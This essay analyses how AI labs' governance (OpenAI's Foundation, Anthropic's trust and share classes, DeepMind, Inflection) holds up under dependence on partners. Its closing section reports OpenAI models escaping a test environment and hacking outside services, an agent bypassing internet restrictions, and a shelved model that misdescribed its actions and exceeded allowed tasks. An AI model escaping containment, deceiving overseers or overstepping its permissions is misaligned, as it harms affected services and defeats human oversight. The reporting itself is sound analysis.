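Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed the restructuring, called the result a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan and considered the committee's approval right the most important gain. Its main complaint was that the people who are supposed to use the Foundation's powers also run the company's board.

OpenAI said it appointed the same directors to both boards "to avoid fragmented governance". A director who knows the business well may oversee it better than an outsider who learns of a product launch on social media, as two of the 2023 directors did. The attorneys general accepted the overlap but required directors who sit on both boards to take annual training, to remind them that their duties are to the mission.

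Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the for-profit. His claim is too strong, since the 2023 board did try to. But the Foundation has since chosen directors who seem less likely to try again. In July 2026, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY joined the boards of both the Foundation and the for-profit (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*).

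In September 2026, however, the OpenAI Foundation appointed a director with more expertise in AI safety than most of his colleagues. Paul Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He joined the safety committee but has no vote on the company's board. His appointment gave the Foundation a second director who serves only the nonprofit, which the attorneys general had required within a year. California's wording had called for a "current" director to take that role, but OpenAI brought in someone new.

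*OpenAI Report Card* lists 11 directors on the Foundation's board, nine of whom also sit on the company's. If the Foundation's board decides by simple majority, it needs six votes to replace a company director. Christiano and Zico Kolter, the two who serve only the Foundation, would have to persuade at least four of the other nine to act against a company board they belong to. The two may have more influence on the safety committee, which can halt a model without replacing any directors.

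The overlap does not by itself make the board more dependent on Microsoft. Not For Private Gain points out that if most directors are loyal to the company, the Foundation's special shares mainly strengthen them against large stockholders such as Microsoft. In February 2025, OpenAI reportedly considered giving the nonprofit special voting rights to fend off a takeover bid by Musk. A board with this protection can more easily refuse a partner, but it can also ignore anyone else who wants it to be more careful.

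Some directors also have outside business interests. *OpenAI Report Card* cites evidence from Musk's lawsuit that Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares in the chip company Cerebras, with which OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract about two months after the recapitalisation. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, which also does business with OpenAI. These interests could weaken the directors' judgement even if OpenAI did not depend on any large cloud company.

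### What the Musk verdict left undecided

Musk's lawsuit could have undone much of the restructuring. Fortune (2026) reports that he asked the court to unwind OpenAI's for-profit structure and redirect $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust. He accused OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves unjustly, and Microsoft of helping with the breach.

On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, a jury of nine took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so the judge did not have to follow its verdict. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the case, saying in court that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding (Michigan Public, 2026). She also dismissed the claim against Microsoft.

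The jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form and did not decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* adds that they did not need to consider whether Microsoft had aided a breach, or OpenAI's defence that Musk had behaved improperly by trying to hire its staff for a rival. OpenAI therefore kept its structure without a ruling that the structure protects the mission. Bloomberg Law reported that the case was heading to appeal with its core claims untested.

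The verdict does not prevent the attorneys general from enforcing their agreements with OpenAI. If they sued over a new breach, they would not face the same timing problem, because the commitments date only from October 2025. But they would have to show that the directors had broken a particular promise or neglected their duty to the mission. That would be difficult if the safety committee had reviewed a model and recorded its reasons for allowing the release.

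## Anthropic's trust, its founders and its non-voting partners

Unlike most directors of the OpenAI Foundation, the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust do not also sit on the company's board. The trust is vulnerable, though, because other people may be able to change or end it. If Amazon or Google could vote to do so, they could remove Anthropic's main safeguard without threatening its supply of chips.

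### How the trust gained a majority of the board

Anthropic wrote an early version of the trust into its investment documents in 2021, before Google or Amazon had invested, and created the present one in 2023. Morley and colleagues explain that the trustees would at first elect one of five directors, then two, then three. Under the charter, they would gain the third seat on 24 May 2027 or eight months after Anthropic's board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first.

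The trust gained the right to elect a majority of Anthropic's board in November 2024. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reported that year that Anthropic had raised $7 billion in the previous twelve months, mostly from Amazon and Google. Their money probably brought the trust's majority forward by about two and a half years.

The trustees were slow to use their new rights. They had planned to elect their first director in autumn 2023, but Anthropic did not announce their choice, Jay Kreps, until May 2024. By then, two of the five original trustees had left, and the trust had not yet replaced them. The board had grown to seven seats by the time Kreps stepped down in May 2026, and the trust still had a vacancy to fill that October. Nothing links these delays to a partner, but empty seats weaken the trust as a check on anyone, including partners.

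Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a year-long search. The trustees now appoint their successors by majority vote, for one-year terms that are renewable without limit. The 2023 design required them to consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive first. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports from the final prospectus that they must also give advance notice to the board's nominating and governance committee. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on that committee, according to a Reuters report that KSL published. The notice does not let her veto a trustee, but the founders can object before the trustees make an appointment.

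Only one of the original five trustees remains, the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other three trustees at the time of the listing were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz considers this a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees who left in the first year include Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who has since joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. The trustees choose directors rather than test models, so experience of running institutions is useful. But they also have to recognise when their directors are handling a dangerous model badly, and they may need outside experts for that.

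The trust also has a narrow purpose. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it expected the trustees to concentrate on extreme events, for example by making sure managers had reasons to test future models for catastrophic risks. It did not expect them to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy, which would normally include a contract to rent chips. The trustees may therefore stay out of the decisions that make Anthropic dependent on its partners, and become involved only when a partner already has leverage.

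### The old rules for overriding the trust

Anthropic announced in 2023 that a supermajority of stockholders could override the trustees, but it did not disclose how large the majority had to be or who held the votes. Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote about AI companies on the website AI Lab Watch, argued that the trust might therefore be powerless. Critics worried that Amazon and Google could hold enough shares to lead such a vote. The rule could also weaken the trust without a vote, because trustees might avoid displeasing investors for fear of losing their powers.

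Stein-Perlman then obtained the company's charter from the State of Delaware and published the thresholds in *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation* (2024). Stockholders could reach them in either of two ways:

| Method | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate votes by three groups | A majority of the founders' voting shares, of the Series A shares and of the other voting preferred shares | 75% of the founders' voting shares, 50% of the Series A shares and 75% of the other voting preferred shares |
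| One combined vote | 75% of all votes | 85% of all votes |

Preferred shares are the kind that investors in private companies usually buy, and Series A was Anthropic's first large funding round. Neither method of overriding the trust counted non-voting preferred shares. Google's shares and Amazon's convertible notes carried no votes, so neither company could have voted to override the trust.

The founders had a much stronger position. From November 2025, anyone with more than 25% of the founders' voting shares could block the first method. If seven founders held equal amounts, any two together would have about 29%, enough to block it. The founders could also block the second method if they held more than 15% of all votes. It is unclear whether they did, because Stein-Perlman found that the number of votes each investor had was not public.

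A change to the charter's terms on the trust also needed the approval of at least 75% of the directors, which meant four on a full board of five. Once the trust had elected three of the five, at least two of those three would have had to agree to weaken it. Stockholders would have found it much easier to change the terms before the trust filled its seats.

Stein-Perlman later softened his criticism and tentatively called the thresholds reasonable. He had also worried about a clause that lets the company and some stockholders go to court to enforce the trust. An independent source told him the clause was normal in Delaware and mattered only if the trust broke its own rules, though he had not verified this. He still wanted Anthropic to publish the trust agreement, because even if the charter was sound, another document could contain a way around it.

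Fortune (2026) reported in June that Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, the critics of self-appointed mission guardians, preferred Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's because its override let a supermajority of investors end the trust. Five months later, the listing changed who could vote.

### Who owns what after the listing

Anthropic now has five classes of common stock. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes four of them from the October filing, and NDTV Profit reports the fifth, which is for employees.

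| Class | Main holders | Voting rights | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | 49.9% of the general vote, divided among all Class A shares | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors, now four of seven | No |
| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
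| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only | No |

The general vote covers most proposals to stockholders and the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. The founders can win any such vote but cannot choose a majority of the board through it, so headlines that seven people control Anthropic are only partly right.

The seven founders each have one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four can decide, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. If they cannot reach a majority, the share's votes are generally split in the same proportion as those of the Class A stockholders. For example, if one founder has left, the other six split three to three, and 60% of Class A votes favour a proposal, then 60% of the share's votes also go to the proposal, and it passes with 60%.

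The founders also own ordinary shares, which by Bercea's figures add up to about 1.7 billion Class A shares, roughly a tenth of the company. These give the founders extra votes, but they don't need them for a majority, because the Class F share always carries 50.1% of the general vote. That holds even if Anthropic issues more stock or the founders give away most of their own, and each has pledged to give away 80%.

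Amazon and Google, by contrast, hold much of the company's value but hardly any votes. Zinner puts Amazon's stake at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4% after the offering and the private sale, before a slight dilution from the underwriters' extra shares. Their combined 28% gives them no general vote, though in a British company with one vote per share it would be enough to block a special resolution.

Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and an investment arm of TSMC also received non-voting Class N shares in the $26 billion private placement. If a partner sells its shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they become Class A shares and the buyer gets the votes. The buyer would still share 49.9% of the general vote with everyone else.

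The exception for votes that the law requires is narrow. Delaware law, for example, generally gives a class of stockholders a vote on charter changes that would harm that class's rights. Amazon and Google could use such a vote to protect their investment, but not to choose directors or release a model.

### Who can change or end the trust now

The old thresholds counted Series A and other preferred shares separately. Anthropic now has only the five classes of common stock in the table, so those rules cannot apply as written. An 85% vote of investors may therefore no longer be able to end the trust.

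The founders' 50.1% is probably not enough to overrule the trust either. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus, notes that amending the trust's share has its own conditions, separate from the general vote. Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees would probably do so through the Class E shares, which give them a vote on limited matters and no money.

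If Mowshowitz is right, the power to override the trust has moved from investors towards the people who run and staff the company. Public stockholders could not override it against the founders' wishes, and partners with Class N shares would have no say. Fried and Reiter preferred Anthropic's structure because they wanted investors to have this power, so their reason would no longer apply.

How easily founders and employees could use the override depends partly on the size of the majority they need among employees, which cannot be inferred from the old thresholds. More than 90% of OpenAI's staff signed the letter demanding Sam Altman's return in 2023, so even a high threshold might give the trust little protection in a similar crisis. OpenAI's employees had to threaten to resign because they had no legal power over the board, whereas Anthropic's employees might be able to get the same result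 by voting.

It also matters whether the directors must agree. If the new charter kept the rule that 75% of directors must approve, six of the seven would have to vote for the change. The trust would have chosen at least three of those six, and the trustees could try to replace them before the vote. Without such a rule, the founders and employees could act much faster.

Anthropic can defend such an override. Five trustees who appoint their own successors might become careless or pursue their own aims, and employees know more about the models than outside investors do. The company told investors that it wanted to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". But the trust exists partly to check the founders, and it is a weaker check if they can help remove it. Employees who own shares also have a financial reason to oppose a long delay, even though their Class E shares pay them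 nothing.

The trustees' control of the board is also limited because, according to Zinner, one of their four seats has an additional approval requirement. If the approver refused and the seat stayed empty, the trust would again have chosen only three of six directors, too few to dismiss a chief executive whom the other three supported.

If Anthropic ended the trust, or the trust's share passed to someone not committed to the mission, Anthropic would still be a public benefit corporation. KSL reports that the company's directors would still have to follow the rules on its public purpose, but no independent body would choose them for their willingness to do so.

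Lichtenberg reports that the founders' special share lapses once the founders' company has had fewer than three of the seven as members for 90 days. According to Libnanews, those 90 days start a further period of 450 days, after which Anthropic takes the share back without paying for it. The trust's share has no expiry date. Once the founders' share is gone, Class A stockholders will elect the directors the trust does not choose, and the board will divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic at that stage. The trust may therefore be at its weakest now, while the founders are still there and the company is making its largest commitments to partners.

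### What partners can do without votes

A partner that wants to influence Anthropic can do so only through contracts for chips, sales and financing. Zinner describes suppliers' rights over when Anthropic can draw promised money, which deliveries trigger a payment and what happens if it fails to pay rent. AMD, for example, agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock as the lab received and installed AMD's chips. It paid $2.5 billion at the listing, and the rest still depends on delivery and installation. Installing the chips late could delay that money, but delaying a model's release would not by itself break the condition.

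As Zinner points out, the existence of these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. To show that a partner had used a contract against the trust, critics would need evidence such as a message linking new chips to the choice of a director, or a payment withheld after a safety delay. The CMA found in 2024 that Anthropic did not defer to Google, but no comparable inquiry has covered the much larger contracts of 2026.

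A partner could still affect the trust indirectly, through the people who can reportedly override it. Suppose the trustees install directors who halt a model for a year, and a cloud company responds by refusing to reserve chips for the next one. The cloud company cannot vote to overrule the trustees, but founders and employees who fear for Anthropic's future might. Dependence on the cloud company would then have hollowed out the trust.

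As far as outsiders know, that has not happened. On the four-part test, the trust clearly has a power, but no partner is known to have blocked it, and the trustees are not known to have held back for fear of a partner. For now, the founders probably limit the trust more than the partners do. They win every general vote, help choose the three other directors and can reportedly join with employees to override the trustees. They would have these powers even if Anthropic did not rely on partners for chips.

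## DeepMind and Inflection, labs absorbed by a partner

Anthropic depends on its partners, but it still has its own board, trust and staff. Partners absorbed two other labs. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and Microsoft hired nearly everyone at Inflection in 2024 without buying the company.

### The ethics board in DeepMind's sale

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI. Google confirmed in January 2014 that it had bought the company. The Christian Science Monitor's *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* reported that Google was creating an AI ethics board as part of the deal.

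The terms stayed secret for years. In 2019, Hodson reported in *DeepMind and Google* that the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement before the sale. It gave an Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever DeepMind created it, so that Google could not take it over unilaterally. All three founders reportedly sat on the board. These details came from anonymous sources, and DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement.

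If this account is right, Google promised not to use one of its rights as owner. Grossman and Hart doubted that an owner could make such a promise binding. The promise covered only AGI, so Google could still decide DeepMind's budget, products and management. Someone would also have to determine when AGI had arrived, as with OpenAI's AGI clause.

Three years after the sale, the Guardian ran an article titled *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* Suleyman said in 2017 that the internal board dealt with AGI, which Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups* described as a problem 10 to 30 years away. The secrecy probably weakened the board, because outsiders might never hear about a protest resignation that could embarrass the owner if it were public.

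### The bid for independence

DeepMind's leaders wanted more than a contract about AGI. *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* relays a May 2021 Wall Street Journal investigation by Parmy Olson. The founders thought no single company should control such powerful AI, so one idea was a legal structure like those nonprofit groups use. Hassabis told staff on a video call that April that the talks were over, according to the passage quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021). An ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and how Google applied it. If this board replaced the earlier one, Google was in effect overseeing itself.

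Google could refuse because it owned DeepMind and paid for its losses. In 2017 DeepMind lost £282 million, even after charging other companies owned by Alphabet, Google's parent, £54 million for its services. An independent DeepMind with the same spending and without those fees would have needed to find £336 million that year.

The founders had some leverage over Google. Hodson thought it came mainly from the researchers' loyalty to Hassabis, since Google would rather employ them indirectly than lose them to Facebook or Apple. DeepMind's scientific successes also gave Google good publicity, and Google's co-founder Larry Page was sympathetic. But Alphabet reportedly made the founders wait two more years before they could leave with their full payment from the sale, which would have made it more expensive for them to carry out a threat to leave.

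This kind of leverage depends on particular people. *Book review*, on Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 book about Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*, describes tension around 2017 between Hassabis and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. By this account, Google's founders understood the future of AI better than Pichai did but were not active enough in the company to offset his focus on the near term. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). He may still have a lot of influence, but his successors will not automatically inherit it.

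DeepMind had already lost control of one part of its work. In February 2016 it set up a health division and a panel of nine outside experts to review what the division did. In the University of Cambridge's *A New model for oversight of technology companies?*, a panel member called the panel an ambitious new approach to oversight. DeepMind had repeatedly promised never to share patients' data with Google. In November 2018 Google took over the division's main product, an app called Streams that several hospitals used. MIT Technology Review's *Google's decision to absorb DeepMind's health division has sparked privacy fears* said this made the promise look weaker. The takeover shows that an owner can move a project away from the unit whose promises and reviewers were supposed to govern it, though it isn't evidence that Google misused any data.

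### Safety work inside Google

DeepMind's safety work continued after the talks failed. In early 2025, Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* described an internal review body, the Responsibility and Safety Council, that evaluates the lab's research, projects and collaborations. Two of the lab's executives, Lila Ibrahim and Helen King, chaired it. They would know the work well, but their employer could replace them. Unlike Anthropic's trustees, they had no separate legal power over the company.

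The lab also has its Frontier Safety Framework and a research agreement with the UK government's AI Security Institute, announced in AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*. The two had already worked together on testing frontier models. Their joint research includes monitoring a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers, for signs that it is not acting as people intend. Government testers do not depend on Google for their jobs, so they may notice or report problems that an internal council would not. But testing a model does not by itself give them the authority to stop its release.

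DeepMind made some of its older promises in its own name. It said in *We want AI to benefit the world, so we must be thoughtful* that it had signed public pledges against using its technologies for lethal autonomous weapons. A subsidiary's pledge does not normally bind its parent company, so the pledge's value depends on whether the parent chooses to respect it.

### Whether Google hollowed out DeepMind's governance

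DeepMind does not clearly pass even the first part of the four-part test. Its founders never obtained the independent structure they wanted, so that structure never had any power to lose. The Ethics Board may have had a real power, but it applied only to AGI. Google DeepMind has not announced that it has built AGI, so the board's main power has not come into play, if the contract is still in force.

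DeepMind's leaders tried to gain new powers, and Google stopped them. This does not count as hollowing out, because they lost an open negotiation with the lab's owner.

The third part is what would have happened without Google. An independent DeepMind could have chosen any legal structure its investors accepted, but they might have wanted an ordinary one, as OpenAI's investors later did. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group, Google Brain. Alba and Love (2023) reported in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* that the aim was to "significantly accelerate" progress and keep Google from falling behind. An independent DeepMind would have faced the same competition and might have sped up for the same reason. On the fourth part, there is no good public evidence that the failure of the talks led DeepMind to skip a safety test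 or release a model too early.

Google's ownership may have protected DeepMind's research. Hassabis disliked spending time raising money, according to *Book review*, and chose Google over a higher offer from Facebook. After the sale he could pay hundreds of researchers without selling a product or satisfying new investors every year or two. Five years after the sale, Hodson wrote that Google had interfered little. By then DeepMind had produced AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

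Without Google, DeepMind would probably have had to stay much smaller or find another rich partner. It had plenty of cash when it sold, and Hassabis had sketched a plan to fund research by making video games. But he had closed his previous games studio in 2005 after several of its titles flopped, and games probably would not have covered a staff bill of £200 million in 2017.

The protection lasted only while Google was content to fund long-term research, because an owner that wants faster products can reorganise its lab without negotiating.

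### Microsoft's deal with Inflection

In March 2022, Suleyman founded another lab, Inflection, with Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman. It was a public benefit corporation, and its main product was Pi, a free chatbot designed to be a friendly and emotionally intelligent companion.

Microsoft had invested in Inflection and given it a line of credit. But Inflection had built its large computing cluster with the chipmaker Nvidia and CoreWeave, a specialist cloud company, so Microsoft does not seem to have controlled Inflection's chips as it once controlled OpenAI's.

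On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of their colleagues. Inflection had about 70 employees, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million After Hiring Staff* (2024). The payments come from a source who spoke to Bloomberg, and South China Morning Post's *Microsoft to pay Inflection AI US$650 million after hiring most of staff* gives the split. The CMA's ruling describes the other terms but removes the sums. Together they show that Microsoft:

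- paid $620 million for a licence to Inflection's technology, which Inflection could also license to others;
- paid about $30 million for a promise by Inflection and its shareholders not to sue over the hiring;
- increased Inflection's line of credit and removed restrictions on how it could spend the money;
- took over access to computing clusters;
- agreed to have some of its new employees help Inflection keep its systems running for a time.

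Microsoft told the CMA that buying Inflection outright was not an option, because it already had a chatbot, Copilot, and did not want Pi's users or another trademark. It wanted Inflection's staff, and the licence let them use what they had already built there without risking a lawsuit.

Investors also did well enough to have little reason to object. Hu and Varghese, in *Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal while poaching top talents*, reported that Inflection used the licence fee to pay some investors 1.5 times their investment. The full $650 million would have covered that return on about $433 million of investment. *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection* notes that Inflection had raised $1.3 billion the year before, at a $4 billion valuation. Other investors must therefore have received less or been paid from other money.

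Inflection still owned its models and Pi. It appointed a new chief executive, Sean White, on the day of the announcement and shifted towards selling AI to businesses. That August it limited how many messages Pi's free users could send, to reduce the strain on its chips. Its directors presumably had the same legal duties as before, but almost all the people who had built its models had left. The CMA pointed out that models and chatbots can quickly become obsolete unless a skilled team keeps developing them.

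### Whether dependence caused Inflection's collapse

Inflection's directors had real power because Microsoft would not make its job offers until the company and its shareholders had agreed not to sue. If the directors had refused, some staff might still have resigned, but Microsoft would have faced a legal fight and could not safely have used Inflection's technology.

Nothing public suggests that a director tried to use this power to protect the public purpose. According to an account given to the CMA, Inflection considered other plans, including selling to businesses with its existing team, before deciding that the deal was the right choice. The CMA removed so much of the text about the company's reasons that outsiders cannot tell whether the board agreed mainly because it thought the deal was best or mainly because its lender left it no choice, which would mean it had lost its independence.

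Inflection's commercial weakness is a good alternative explanation. The CMA found that Pi had a very small share of UK visits to chatbot websites and, unlike many rivals, had failed to gain or keep users. Pi was about as accurate as many competing chatbots, but none of the potential business customers that looked at Inflection's models found them more attractive than those of established rivals. Any company with enough money and chips could probably have made a similar offer, whether or not it had lent to Inflection.

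Inflection therefore ended up much as the critics describe, with its legal form intact but little left for its directors to govern. The evidence does not show that dependence on Microsoft caused this, or that safety suffered. The team may have worked under stricter or looser rules at Microsoft than at Inflection. But because Microsoft is an ordinary corporation, Inflection's public purpose no longer legally constrained what the team built next.

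### Why governance does not follow the staff

Suppose an imaginary lab, Halyard, has a trust that can veto any sale of the company. Halyard is worth $10 billion with its researchers and $2 billion without them. A partner needs the trust's consent to buy the company but not to hire its researchers. If the partner hires them, it gets most of what it wanted, and the trust keeps a veto over the sale of a company worth $2 billion. The trust can still refuse to license Halyard's existing models, but that matters less if the researchers can soon build better ones.

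The CMA's ruling on Inflection showed that merger law can cover such a deal, but most safety governance mechanisms cannot. Anthropic's trust would have no authority over researchers who left for a partner, just as OpenAI's nonprofit board would have had none over staff who accepted Microsoft's offer in 2023. A lab that only rents chips from a partner keeps its researchers, so its board or trustees still have authority over them, even when under pressure.

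DeepMind's founders made an agreement that reportedly gave the Ethics Board control over the technology no matter who owned it. A lab could similarly license its models only to buyers who accept certain safety tests. But such a condition would not normally cover new models that former employees build elsewhere using what they know.

A large company's safety governance also stops applying to researchers who leave. Axios reported in August 2026 that Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and several colleagues were leaving to start a company in which Google would invest. Google DeepMind's safety council will have no authority over their work unless the new company agrees to it.

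## Whether safety policies give way under commercial dependence

If dependence on partners weakens safety governance, the effect should appear early in the labs' published safety policies, which the labs can rewrite themselves. A lab might soften a rule before it became expensive to follow, or ignore the rule when it applied. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, while OpenAI twice paused training and then called off the release of a new model.

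### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's original policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company still promised not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had measures to keep the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that promise.

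Anthropic now commits itself to a delay in only two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could fit two years of recent AI progress into one:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
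- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), in force from April, keeps an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors. These commitments apply in two situations, and Anthropic itself judges whether either has arisen. If it were in a close race with one careless rival, neither would apply, and it could go ahead.

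In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments, though he thought dropping them openly was more honest than quietly breaking them later. Such an open change does not count as hollowing out, but dependence on partners could still have caused it.

### Whether Anthropic blamed partners or rivals

Anthropic's main argument is that if one lab pauses while others continue, the least careful labs set the pace and the lab that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen.

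In a post published the same day, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons: tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone. As an example of the last, it cited a report in which the research organisation RAND considered security against the most capable states' top-priority operations "currently not possible". According to Firstpost, Anthropic also told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

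None of these reasons mentions Amazon, Google or any other partner. That is only weak evidence that partners had no influence, because a company would be unlikely to announce that its cloud supplier had pressed it to relax a safety rule. The new terms are better evidence. Leading the field is one of the situations in which Anthropic still promises to delay, even though its compute bills would be just as large then and its partners would be just as eager for new models to sell. A lab that mainly feared its suppliers would have had little reason to retain that promise, but it makes sense for one that mainly feared its rivals.

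Dependence may still have made competition more threatening. A lab with large fixed bills has more to lose by falling behind, because rivals would take the customers whose payments cover those bills. But Anthropic changed the policy before its April agreement with Amazon and its contracts with SpaceXAI, so those bills were not yet due, though some of the negotiations may already have begun.

Anthropic's October share filing provides similar evidence. Mowshowitz reads it as meaning that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever others do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. He thinks the filing understates the costs Anthropic would accept for safety. He also reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it cannot use AI to speed up its AI research. A company selling shares has reason to sound like a normal business, so the filing is a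 poor guide to what the directors would do in an emergency. But it does suggest that Anthropic did not want investors to expect long pauses.

### New checks in the weaker policy

The new policy also gives Anthropic's trustees an effective veto that they do not have under the company's charter. Normally the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, the employee who runs the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough, and tell the board and the trust afterwards. But if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely because rivals' models already pose similar risks, the board and the trust must both approve the risk report. The trustees therefore have a veto when competitive pressure to proceed is greatest, but it is fragile because the board can change the policy after only consulting them.

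The responsible scaling officer must also review major contracts, such as partnerships to distribute models, for consistency with the policy. The officer could catch a clause that would give up the lab's freedom to delay a release. But the officer works for the company, and the policy now contains fewer firm promises, so a contract is less likely to conflict with it.

A partner's contract could also limit what the public learns. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months and may remove passages to meet "contractual obligations with third parties". For highly capable models, if the public report leaves out important information, an outside reviewer has to see a fuller version and will comment publicly on whether the omissions were reasonable.

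### OpenAI's two pauses and its shelved model

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that Astra, an unreleased model, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the delay in releasing Astra.

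OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. The pause covered the latest models OpenAI meant to release. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that smaller runs and work on products for customers continued.

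In September an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and reached the live internet, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training after 11 days.

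During this second pause, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) relays a report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. In some tests it inaccurately described what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks it was allowed to do.

| Decision | Dates in 2026 | Trigger | Known cost |
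|---|---|---|---|
| Pause in some training | Two weeks, announced 18 August; largest run held until 28 August | The Hugging Face attack and early evidence about Astra | "Great cost and delays" to research, with no sum given |
| Wider pause in training and tool use | About 20 September to 1 October | An agent's access to an outside chatbot | 11 days of training on the most capable models |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | Confirmed 28 September | Results of internal tests | A planned October launch in ChatGPT and Codex |

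These decisions count against the claim that a dependent lab cannot afford to stop. OpenAI owed its cloud suppliers enormous sums and was preparing to sell shares to the public. According to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, it announced that it was shelving the model one day before its annual developers' conference. The timing was inconvenient because it left OpenAI with one fewer product to show there.

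The pause reveals little about OpenAI's mission guardians. OpenAI's posts of 18 August and 1 September do not name the person or body that ordered it. Saachi Jain, who explained the shelving to the press, heads safety systems at OpenAI and is a manager, not a board director. The Safety and Security Committee could have halted the release, but managers may have stopped it on their own. If so, the pause does not show whether the committee could overrule managers who wanted to go ahead.

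The two posts also don't mention any partner pressing for or against the pause. Such posts would probably leave out a private call from a cloud company, so a partner could still have objected.

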